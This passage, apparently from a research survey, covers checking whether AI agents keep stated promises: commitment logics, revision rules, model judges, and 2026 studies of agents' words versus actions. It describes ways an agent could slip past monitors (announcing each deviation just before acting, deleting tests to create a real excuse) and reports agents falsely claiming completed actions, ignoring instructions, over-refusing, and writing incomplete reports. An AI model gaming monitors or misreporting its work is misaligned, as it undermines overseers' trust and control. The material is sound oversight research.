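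A stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy, but it can eliminate most of the correct ones. Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, but with a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent followed the malicious instructions. A developer choosing a monitor therefore needs to know what share of bad cases it catches at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

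## When may an agent drop a stated intention without breaking it?

Suppose the coding agent promises to leave the config files alone, then finds that the bug is a wrong value in settings.yaml. A literal check would pass an agent that kept its promise and left the bug in place. Most developers would rather have the agent change its plan and tell them. A fair check therefore has to distinguish a change of plan from a broken promise.

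### Intentions that an agent can reconsider

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as stable but open to reconsideration. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) explains that agents need this stability because they have limited time to think and can't weigh all their options again at every step. Once an agent has made a decision, it and anyone who works with it can plan other actions around that decision. Bratman's intentions are also partial plans, as Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. For example, "I'll fix the bug and run the tests" leaves open which file to edit. Choosing the file later fills in the plan without changing it, so the agent has no revision to announce.

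Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, used logic to state when an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version that includes the agent's reason. An agent has a persistent goal p, for a reason q, if

believes(not p) and wants(F p) and (wants(F p) W (believes(p) or believes(G not p) or believes(not q)))

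The agent believes that p is false now and wants p to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that its reason for wanting p no longer holds.

An agent that promises "I'll run the tests" because it is about to commit may drop that goal once the tests have run, if it concludes that they can't run, or if the developer calls off the commit. It must not drop the goal just because the tests are slow. How easily the agent can drop the goal depends on how broadly the reason is stated. If the reason is "this is the best way to check the fix", the agent may drop the goal whenever there is a better way.

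The definition requires p to be false at the start, but the config promise is already true then because the config files are untouched. It therefore needs to be reworded, for example as "the bug is fixed and the config is unchanged". When the agent traces the bug to settings.yaml, it comes to believe that p will never be true, so it may give up the goal.

The definition also implies that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, as the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to Cohen and Levesque's theory. Having just done it, the agent can't believe that it hasn't. An agent that immediately reran the tests to see whether a failure recurred would therefore be doing so unintentionally. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) solves this by attaching an expected outcome to each intended action. Expected outcomes are also useful for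 translating promises into checks, since "I'll run the tests to check the fix" calls for a test run after the fix.

A monitor can't apply these conditions directly, because a trace doesn't show what an agent believes. Jennings separates a commitment from its "convention", the rule for when to reassess the commitment and what to do then. A project can do the same by keeping one predicate for "no config edits" and choosing the revision rule separately.

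### Telling the other party

An agent that privately drops a goal can mislead people who rely on it. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a driver, A, who is leading another driver, B, home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, the rules for individual goals let him give up and speed away. Under their definition of a joint commitment, anyone who privately finds that the goal has been achieved or is impossible acquires a new goal of making this known to the other.

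This explains why an agent should announce a revision, but it sets no deadline. A coding agent could edit the config and tell the developer an hour later. A check must also require the agent to announce the revision before it deviates.

### Who may release whom?

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation between parties rather than a state of mind. In the form C(x, y, G, p), the debtor x owes the creditor y the condition p, under the norms of a group G that also settles disputes. Here the coding agent is x, the developer is y, G could be the project, and p could be "the config files stay unchanged until the task is done". A monitor can check p because whether it holds is a question of fact.

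| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| create | the commitment begins | the debtor, for example by promising |
| discharge | the debtor fulfils the commitment | the debtor, by making p true |
| cancel | the debtor withdraws | the debtor, if the group's rules allow it |
| release | the commitment ends without success or failure | the creditor or the group |
| delegate | another agent becomes the debtor | the new debtor or the group |
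| assign | someone else becomes the creditor | the present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

The agent can try to withdraw its promise, but only the developer or the project can release the agent from it. If the developer later asks for a longer timeout in settings.yaml, a monitor can treat that request as a release for that edit. The monitor should accept releases only from the developer's own messages, not from files that the agent reads.

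*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) describes a life cycle for conditional commitments. The examples in this table use the promise "If the tests fail, I'll undo my last edit."

| State | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| conditional | the "if" part isn't true yet | the tests haven't failed |
| detached | the "if" part is true | the tests have failed and the edit is still there |
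| satisfied | the debtor has done what it promised | the agent has undone the edit |
| expired | time ran out before the "if" part came true | the task ended without a failed test |
| terminated | the creditor released the debtor, or the debtor cancelled while the commitment was conditional | the agent withdrew the promise before testing |
| violated | the debtor cancelled after the commitment became detached | the tests failed and the agent announced that it would keep the edit |

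A commitment is active both before its condition is met (conditional) and after (detached), and the parties can also suspend and reactivate it. An agent that promises to undo an edit but never does hasn't cancelled the commitment, so a monitor also needs a deadline to tell when it has been broken. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) adds deadlines and lets the rules specify who may act. In its car-rental example, anyone may pay the customer's bill. A developer would similarly have to decide whether a test run on the project's own server fulfils the agent's promise.

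Chesani and colleagues treat an unconditional promise as a conditional one whose condition is true from the beginning, so "I won't touch the config files" is detached as soon as the agent makes it. Under Meneguzzi and colleagues' rules, any withdrawal by the agent is then a violation, even if the bug turns out to be in those files. Singh instead leaves cancellation to a policy, which can forbid it, allow it at will, or make it depend on some condition.

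### Checks that allow revision

To allow announced revisions, a monitor can replace "always A" with "A until a revision", written A W revise. The config promise and the fresh-test reading become

not config_edit W revise

(commit → (not edit S test)) W revise

Here "revise" means a message that withdraws the promise in question. Each promise needs its own version, or else "I'll skip the tests" would also permit config edits. These examples show the effect on the config promise:

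| Events after the promise | Literal check | Check that allows revision |
|---|---|---|
| source edit, commit | satisfied | satisfied |
| revision, config edit | violated | revised |
| config edit, revision | violated | violated |
| revision, source edit | satisfied | revised |

The formula is true in both "revised" rows, but the monitor should report them separately from "satisfied", because otherwise an agent that withdrew every promise would have a perfect record. A revision may also contain a new promise, such as "I have to change settings.yaml, but I'll leave the other config files alone", and the monitor should start checking that promise.

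Agents often send a message and a tool call in the same turn. If the trace records both as one moment, the formula accepts the edit even though the announcement didn't come first. A stricter version rejects it:

not config_edit W (revise and not config_edit)

For a promise to do something, "F test" (eventually test) becomes "F (test or revise)". The agent breaks this kind of promise by not acting, so no deviating act marks when the announcement is due. The agent could reasonably be required to announce the change before it commits or sends its final report, while the developer can still ask for the tests.

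### The one-step loophole

An agent can pass all these checks by announcing each deviation immediately before making it, for example by writing "Change of plan: I'll edit settings.yaml" and then editing the file. The checks then test only whether the agent announces what it does. That is still useful to a developer who is watching, but it gives nobody else time to object. Singh warns that arbitrary cancellation would defeat the purpose of commitments.

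A project could limit revisions, for example to one per task, but the agent might use that one revision on the promise that matters most, and an honest agent may need several during a long task. The more selective rule from Meneguzzi and colleagues' life cycle lets the agent withdraw "If the tests fail, I'll undo my last edit" before the tests fail but not afterwards, when keeping the promise has become inconvenient.

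The project could also require a reason that the monitor can check. Cohen and Levesque's conditions suggest what to look for. If the agent says it can't run the tests because the test program is missing, the trace should contain an earlier failed attempt:

G (revise → P test_unavailable)

This catches an invented excuse, but the agent could create a real one by deleting the test program or misspelling the command. Some reasons are also hard to confirm in time. The best evidence that the bug is in settings.yaml would be a failing test that passes after the value changes, but the agent has to edit the file, or at least a temporary copy, to get that evidence.

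The strongest requirement is consent from the person the agent made the promise to:

not config_edit W release

Requiring the developer's consent closes this loophole as long as the agent can't fake the developer's message. But the agent has to wait for a reply, and a developer who receives many requests may start approving them without reading them. It makes sense to require consent for promises that someone relies on and to accept an announcement for ordinary changes of plan.

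Another approach is to hold the agent to agreed limits instead of a plan. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi have the parties write these limits in a formal language. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects the limits, and a program checks the proof. In their example, a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Its first choice is rated 5, so it books one rated 8. A check against a declared plan to book the first hotel would report a deviation, but under the contract the agent has no plan to revise. The method requires accurate models of the tools and a contract written before work starts, so it doesn't suit a promise that an agent makes in passing.

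### Promises the agent has no means to keep

An agent can revise a promise only if it gets another chance to act. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes may say "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it can't send the reminder or warn the user that none will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment.

They describe a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, meaning that x owes y the action α once φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x. The promise is feasible if some sequence of actions available to the agent would carry out α when φ holds, within δ. It can fail this test in three ways:

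- Capability: no tool can perform the action, as when an agent without email promises to email a summary.
- Temporal: the agent won't be running at the right moment and can't schedule anything.
- Agentive: somebody else has to act, and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

A program can detect a commitment that the agent has no means to keep as soon as the agent makes it. An ordinary monitor allows for any next event, so it would leave "I'll remind you tomorrow" undecided. If the monitor also has information about the agent's tools and when the agent runs, it can determine that the agent has no way to send the reminder and report "violated" immediately. The agent is able to keep a promise like "I won't touch the config files", so only its later actions can show whether it does.

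A feasible promise can also come to nothing if the agent doesn't call the tool it needs. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent makes such a call in the same turn. They don't check the call's arguments, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count. Each response receives the first of these eight labels that fits:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| false claim | the reply reports a lasting action, such as "Reminder set", that no tool call performed | failure |
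| empty | the reply contains a promise that isn't feasible | failure |
| unanchored | a feasible promise lacks the necessary tool call | failure |
| anchored | the agent made the necessary call | desirable |
| done now | the agent completed the request within the turn | desirable |
| over-refusal | the agent declined something it could have done | cost |
| deferral | the agent couldn't do it, and said so or explained how the user could | desirable |
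| other | anything else, such as a reply that only asks a question | neither |

The researchers gave 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. These are the results for a general assistant whose prompt didn't explain what it could do after its turn ended:

| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
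| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2 percent of responses contained an empty commitment and another 8.7 percent made a false claim. A language model did much of the labelling, and human annotators who checked a sample of the failures it flagged agreed with only 69 percent of them. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that the failure rate without tools was at least 31.5 percent.

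The rate is also high because every request invites a promise about the future. The researchers estimate only about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies in 2023 and 2024 logs of chatbots without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 percent of responses without tools, mostly because it declined requests it couldn't fulfil. It also assigned the labels, so it judged its own replies.

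The researchers tried three remedies on the open models. Stating in the prompt when the agent runs and what it remembers reduced the failure rate without tools to 25.0 percent, but made no difference when the agent had a scheduler. Explicit instructions to call the right tool or decline cut the failure rate by 40.6 percentage points without tools and by 4.4 points with a scheduler. But with the scheduler they also made the models refuse 8.8 points more of the requests they could have fulfilled.

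The third remedy was to run the checker on each reply before the user saw it and have the model rewrite any reply that failed. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where over-refusals rose by only 0.8 points. Rewriting can't add a missing tool call, so if the model didn't schedule a reminder, the user still won't get one, even though the rewritten reply is honest.

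## Which statements resist being turned into a check?

An agent may be able to keep a promise that no program can check. When a coding agent writes "I'll think this through first", for example, the thinking isn't a tool call, so it leaves no event in the trace. Other statements are hard to turn into checks for other reasons, and the reason determines how much a monitor can still test.

| Example | Obstacle | Best partial check |
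|---|---|---|
| "I'll think it through." | The trace has no event for it | Did the agent read the relevant files before its first edit? |
| "I'll write clean code." | Someone has to judge what counts as clean | Does the code meet agreed minimum conditions? |
| "I'm doing this to help you." | A motive isn't an action | Does the agent still do it in test runs where nothing else rewards it? |
| "I would stop if you asked." | Nobody asked | Does the agent stop when copies of the run include a request? |
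| "I'll treat all users alike." | One trace shows only one user | Do runs that differ only in the user end the same way? |
| "I'll fix it eventually." | It is never too late | Has the agent fixed it by an agreed deadline? |
| "If the tests fail, I'll undo my last edit." | The tests never failed | Does the agent undo the edit in a test run with a deliberate failure? |

The missing deadline is the easiest to remedy, because the developer can ask for one. The other partial checks need more care.

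Reading files is only indirect evidence of thinking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the files that a coding agent ought to inspect for each task, and counts a violation if the agent misses one or reads files outside the list. Violation rates ranged from 18.5 to 98.5 percent, depending on the agent and the kind of task. Only the missed files matter for checking a promise to think. An agent that changed a function without opening the files that use it can hardly have thought the change through, but an agent that opened them all may not have thought about them either. For statements about knowledge, such as "I'll make sure I understand the cause", Barke and Murali propose a related check on whether the trace already contained evidence for a belief when the agent acted on it.

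Barke and Murali give "rotten food" and "busy intersection" as examples of evaluative wording. A fallible model may have to decide whether such words apply, and their meaning depends on context, since traffic that makes an intersection busy at 2 a.m. might count as quiet at rush hour. They suggest recording how such concepts relate to others, for instance that rotten food is never safe to eat. If an agent promises clean code, a developer could similarly agree with it that clean code contains no leftover debugging output and no unused functions. Code that fails either condition breaks the promise, but code can meet both and still be a mess, so in that case the monitor should report "no problem found" rather than "satisfied".

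To test "I would stop if you asked", a developer can copy the files and conversation partway through a run, add a request to stop, and let the copy continue in isolation. One trial isn't enough, because an agent can behave differently each time. Even if it stops in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, because an agent with that rate would pass all 20 about 5 percent of the time. A similar experiment can test stated motives. If an agent says it writes extra tests to help the developer, but stops writing them when they no longer affect its score, the stated motive was at best incomplete.

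### Promises about more than one run

"I'll treat all users alike" is a hyperproperty, a condition on a set of traces rather than on a single trace. Suppose a customer-service agent may use its discretion over refunds for late parcels. It refunds Anna and refuses Ben, whose parcel was just as late. Each trace complies with the refund policy, and the difference appears only when a program compares them:

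for every pair of traces s and t: same_case(s, t) → same_decision(s, t)

LTL can't express this condition because its formulas describe one trace at a time. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can refer to several traces at once. Barke and Murali suggest HyperLTL for a similar requirement, that an agent's output must not depend on material from a source marked unreliable.

Two traces are enough to show that the agent violates the formula, but no finite number can show that it will always satisfy it. The formula may also be too strict, because an agent whose decisions vary at random might refund Anna on one attempt and refuse her on the next, which is erratic but not biased against Ben. A better check is to repeat the same requests many times with only the names swapped, and compare the refund rates. Someone also has to define "same case", for example by deciding whether ten years as a customer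 justifies a different answer.

### Open texture

A check can work for months before a case arises that nobody had considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture", and it exists even for words that seem perfectly clear. In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert quotes his explanation that we can't foresee every circumstance in which a statement would be true or false. One of Waismann's examples was a cat that grew to a gigantic size. People normally use the word "cat" without difficulty, but they would hesitate to use it for this animal. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he attributed open texture to most empirical concepts but not all.

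More accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, according to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*. For example, a limit of 100 lines can remove the vagueness of a word like "small". With open texture, a more detailed definition settles the cases its author thought of, but the next unforeseen case may fall outside it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He thought rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working truck used as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that we can't tell whether the rule covers it without considering the rule's purpose. Schauer points out that Fuller was challenging the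 claim that a rule's words alone can settle its clear cases, and presumably had little disagreement with Hart about the penumbra.

Both problems can affect the promise "I won't touch the config files". Suppose the developer and the agent agree that this means everything in the settings folder and any file called settings.yaml. The agent then puts a new timeout in a database table that the program reads when it starts. The table isn't a file, but it does the same job as a config file, so it belongs to Hart's penumbra. Later the agent edits a settings.yaml that only holds sample data for a test. Like Fuller's truck, this file fits the words of the rule but probably not its purpose, which was to protect the live system.

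A predicate immediately returns true or false for a new kind of case, with no sign that the case is new, whereas a court can hear arguments about it. The developer can allow for a third answer by listing what counts as config and what doesn't, and having the monitor refer everything else to a person. This would catch the database table, provided the trace records changes to it, but not the sample file, because its name puts it on the list of what counts as config.

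### What happened with real instructions

The most detailed evidence on how much ordinary language can become a check comes from instructions people write for agents. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which hold project-specific instructions for coding agents, from public projects. A small language model extracted 14,902 instructions and applied three criteria. An instruction is explicit if it is stated directly in the file, actionable if it describes a concrete behaviour, and observable if compliance can be judged from the files an agent produces. One researcher checked the model's work on 84 of the versions.

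| Instructions that are … | Whole collection, classed by the model | Hand-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| explicit | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| explicit and actionable | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| explicit, actionable and observable | 44.0% | 27.7% |

The two columns differ mainly in the last row, because the model labelled too many instructions as observable. It passed 6,552 instructions to the next stage, but only about 4,000 would have qualified if the hand-checked share held for the whole collection.

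"Run the linter" fails the third criterion because a linter, a program that looks for errors and style problems in code, can run without changing any file. That failure reflects the study's evidence, which was the files before and after each commit, the commit message and the branch name. A trace of tool calls would show whether the agent ran the linter, so promises about how an agent will work, such as "I'll run the tests", are easier to check from a trace than these percentages suggest.

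For each of the 6,552 instructions, another small model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests. Each test consisted of two invented commits, one that followed the instruction and one that didn't. The researchers' program accepted a script if

- it passed at least two of the ten tests, and
- at least one other script also passed at least 60 percent of the tests that it passed.

This produced an accepted script for 4,123 instructions, or 62.9 percent. In most of the other cases, either no script passed two tests or no second script agreed with the best one. The acceptance rate was highest for instructions about configuration, at 75.6 percent, and below half for those about security.

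The rule is lenient because the first version, which required scripts to agree exactly, eliminated almost every instruction in a trial. A wrong script could still pass if the model misread an instruction consistently, because the same model wrote both the scripts and the tests.

One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 of them, or 71.3 percent, did what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file says to give tests descriptive names, "such as test_login_timeout", the faulty script would accept only that name. Together, the two rates suggest that about 45 percent of the qualifying instructions received a correct script. A stronger model would probably do better, since both models in the study were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware.

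These figures come from people's instructions to agents, so they apply to agents' own statements only by analogy. Because people write standing rules for a whole project and an agent usually talks about its current task, the agent's promises may name particular files and commands more often. But nobody edits those promises for clarity, as a team might edit its instruction file.

### Passing without a test

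Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3 percent reported compliance when a commit changed no relevant file, a problem known as vacuous satisfaction. For example, a script that searches for badly named Python functions will find none in a commit that changes only a text document, so it reports compliance.

To reduce empty passes, where a commit passes only because the instruction doesn't apply to it, Voria and colleagues ran each script only on commits that contained a type of file used in the script's own tests. This left 50.2 percent of the scripts with no commit to check. In the end, only 2,053 of the 14,902 instructions (13.8 percent) were compared with anything an agent had done. Some empty passes remain, because the filter treats an instruction about one Python module as relevant to every commit that changes a Python file.

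On average, agents followed these 2,053 instructions in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4 percent of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3 percent. The average was 66.0 percent for GitHub Copilot, 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for OpenAI Codex, but each agent had different instructions to follow.

The researchers compare compliance to a switch because agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. That pattern is partly due to thin evidence, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and a quarter had only one. Among instructions with at least five, agents still followed 86 percent either always or never. Faulty scripts could also produce this pattern, however many commits they check. A script that requires an example name will probably fail every commit, and one that can't detect violations will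 pass every commit. The scripts also read whole files rather than just the agent's changes, so an agent could fail because of something a person wrote years earlier. The 37.3 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many instructions agents ignore.

A monitor can avoid much of this confusion by counting how often a promise applied. For a condition of the form G (A → B), it counts the moments at which A was true. "If the tests fail, I'll undo my last edit" might then be reported as "kept, three test failures" or "not triggered". The formula holds in both cases, but only the first is evidence about the agent.

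### Asking a model judge

A model judge can read "I'll write clean code" and the finished code without needing a formula. Researchers usually test such judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this can be high by chance when violations are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

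A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose people find violations in 6 of 200 runs, and a judge flags 7 other runs. The judge missed every violation but still agrees with the people on 187 runs, or 93.5 percent, while kappa is about −0.03.

Do and colleagues report a case very like this. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority decided each label. On whether an agent had wasted computing resources, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with them 93.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of −0.02. The researchers attribute such low values mainly to the rarity of violations. Even so, the 93.5 percent is no evidence that the judge can find one. Two other questions gave these results:

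| Judge | Did the agent read the right files? | Did the agent do what the user asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% (κ = 0.85) | 72.0% (κ = 0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (κ = 0.08) | 68.5% (κ = −0.12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (κ = −0.01) | 70.5% (κ = −0.03) |

The researchers say scores were lower on the second question because a judge has to follow everything the agent did through a long log and work out the combined result. The best judge did well on the first question, but an ordinary program could often answer that one by comparing two lists of files. Newer models may handle long logs better.

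Judges agree with people more closely when someone has spelled out what to look for. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7 percent of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge written notes on each task's subgoals and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with their judge on 41 of 50 checks of whether a step had achieved its intended result, and on 43 of 50 final verdicts.

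How well a judge can check plans depends on what it has to decide. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, had Claude Sonnet 4 grade whether agents followed their stated plans, which is close to checking a statement of intent. On a three-grade scale, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 86.4 percent of 59 runs. It also caught 89 percent of the plan-following errors that experts had marked, but only 52 percent of the errors it reported matched one of theirs. The share of its reports that were correct is probably higher than 52 percent, since the researchers noticed that the experts had missed some real errors.

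When the judge assessed the plan's quality, agreement on the grade fell to 69.5 percent, and the judge's verdicts varied more from one attempt to the next. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) also had judges score plans on eight qualities. The judges' average score matched the human score exactly in at least 60 percent of cases for six qualities, but not for effectiveness or physical plausibility. The paper calls this close alignment, but even on those six, the scores could still differ in up to 40 percent of cases. Checking a promise like "I'll write clean code" requires this kind of evaluation, at which judges are less reliable.

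A judge can also disagree with a fixed check without either being clearly right. Elkoussy and Perez used both to decide whether the tool results in 1,917 traces supported the agent's answer. The two agreed in 77.6 percent of cases, but kappa was only 0.09. The fixed check accepted 20.9 percent of the answers and the judge 6.4 percent. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated passing the fixed check as necessary but not sufficient, but their figures don't fit this explanation. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the fixed check, the two would have agreed in 85.5 percent of cases. Agreement of 77.6 percent means that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the fixed check.

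A judge is most useful for evaluative promises when the developer breaks each promise into specific questions beforehand. Even then, the judge can't make up for missing evidence. A trace without a request to stop doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped, but a judge that has to answer yes or no will still give one of those answers. Its instructions should therefore allow "can't tell".

### Reporting "not checkable"

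A monitor can also leave a statement unchecked. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model judge whether the agent followed them. It accepts only concrete, checkable rules that the text states directly, and returns an empty list if it finds none. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that a program can check, such as the format of a file, from those that need judgement, such as tone. Human reviewers found no false alarms among 13 violations reported by one of AgentPex's judges. They reviewed only two runs that the judge had passed, so their review gives little evidence of how many violations the judge misses.

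A statement marked "not checkable" should stay out of the count of kept promises, as should a promise whose translation was withheld. Suppose an agent makes ten statements. The monitor finds that the agent kept four and broke one. Two never come up, and three can't be checked. Reporting that the agent broke only one promise in ten would be true but misleading, because the monitor could test only five. The developer should see all four numbers.

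It is best to identify an uncheckable statement before the agent starts work, when it can still say something more specific. Voria and colleagues recommend that software warn developers when they write an instruction whose results nobody could observe. An agent that writes "I'll think it through" could get the same warning. It might then promise to read every file that uses a function before editing that function, which a monitor can check.

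## What have comparisons of agents' words and actions found?

In 2026, several research groups compared what agents said with what they did, and their results differed widely. In one experiment, agents broke a promise in 3 to 6 percent of runs. In another, a model agreed to a procedure all ten times and never followed it. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined a broken promise.

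### Do agents carry out the steps they list?

Oota and colleagues came closest to testing agents against their own announcements. Each agent's prompt contained its own written plan, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. They ran three open models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the share of runs in which every checkable step of the plan appeared in the declared order.

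| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench is well below that. The main text gives 66 to 69 percent for WebArena, which doesn't match the paper's table.

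Agents kept to short plans much more often than long ones. These ranges cover the three models, though some of the figures for long plans come from very few runs.

| Steps in the plan | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
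| WebArena | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

This could happen even if agents don't lose track of long plans, because a single missing step breaks the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent had an independent 80 percent chance of carrying out each step, it would keep 51 percent of three-step plans, 33 percent of five-step plans and 11 percent of ten-step plans.

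The check also works poorly for some plans. A "search" plan lists alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge has no reason to go on to the countertop, but the check requires it to visit both. Search plans were rare, so they can explain only a small part of the low rates.

Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed with each other on 71 percent, with a kappa of 0.35, and the program's kappas with the two people were 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues point out that the program disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with each other. This also means that the question often has no clear answer, so we can learn little from a gap of a few points between two models.

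### What happens when software enforces the plan?

Oota and colleagues then let software control the run. The agent declares one of four kinds of plan, and a program built for that kind carries it out. Depending on the kind, the program follows a fixed list of steps, revises the list after each step, splits the task into subgoals, or tries several plans and keeps the best result (search). According to the abstract, success on ALFWorld rose from 48 to 92 percent, but the 92 percent comes from using search on every task, whatever the agent had declared. The middle column below shows the results when the software used the kind of plan the agent declared. All figures are for DeepSeek.

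| Tasks completed | Plan only in the prompt | Declared kind enforced | Best single kind for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 42% | 44% (subgoals) |
| WebArena | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |

Search also benefits from carrying out up to four plans and having a model judge pick the best attempt, an advantage unrelated to whether the agent does what it says it will. When the researchers gave the ordinary agent three attempts and the same judge, search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points depending on the model.

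The software enforces a kind of plan but doesn't guarantee that the agent completes it. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed every step of a fixed list in only 1 percent of runs. When the list could be revised during the run, it completed every step in all runs, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the plan kept changing to suit the run. These results show that a more structured agent often does better work, but not that an agent would do better if it kept to what it had announced.

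### Plans in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They could recover both a plan and a log of actions for 2,646 of them. Instead of asking whether the agent kept the whole plan, they measured how much of it was missing from the log:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is its length, and L is the sequence of logged actions. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence of P and L, which is the longest series of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

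An agent might write, "I'll read the parser, run the tests, edit the parser and run the tests again," but then read two files, edit the parser and run the tests once.

| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, execute, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, execute |
| Longest common subsequence | read, write, execute |

Three of the four planned steps match, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Oota and colleagues' check would simply count this plan as broken.

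The average divergence was 0.357, so a little over a third of the planned steps had no match in the right order. Divergence had no detectable connection with whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35). Either many of the departures were harmless or the measure was too crude to pick out the ones that mattered.

The measure is crude. The researchers sorted every planned step and every action into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. If the agent plans to edit the parser but edits settings.yaml instead, the plan and the action still match because both are writing. Running the tests and committing would both normally count as executing, so the measure doesn't distinguish "test, then commit" from "commit, then test". Long logs can also match plans by chance. The typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions.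 If the six types were equally common and came in random order, 59 actions would contain any given six-step plan about 94 percent of the time.

Other errors make agents look less consistent than they were. The extraction model's precision was 0.807, so about a fifth of the steps it found in agents' prose weren't stated there. Over a third of all steps came from task lists that the agents had filled in, which needed no extraction, so invented steps make up roughly 12 percent of the total. If none of them matched anything in the log, they would account for about a third of the measured divergence.

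The researchers also combined all of an agent's plans in a session into one. For example, an agent might write a task list, "edit the parser, run the tests", and later add, "I'll read the parser and then edit it." The combined plan would be "write, execute, read, write". If the agent then reads, edits and tests, its divergence is 0.5, even though it did everything it said it would. When a session had both a task list and plans in prose, the two overlapped very little.

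### What agents said afterwards

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly compared the agents' final reports with the logs of their actions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions in the log. A typical report contained four claims, so some omission is inevitable, but the omissions mean that a developer can't use the report as a substitute for the log.

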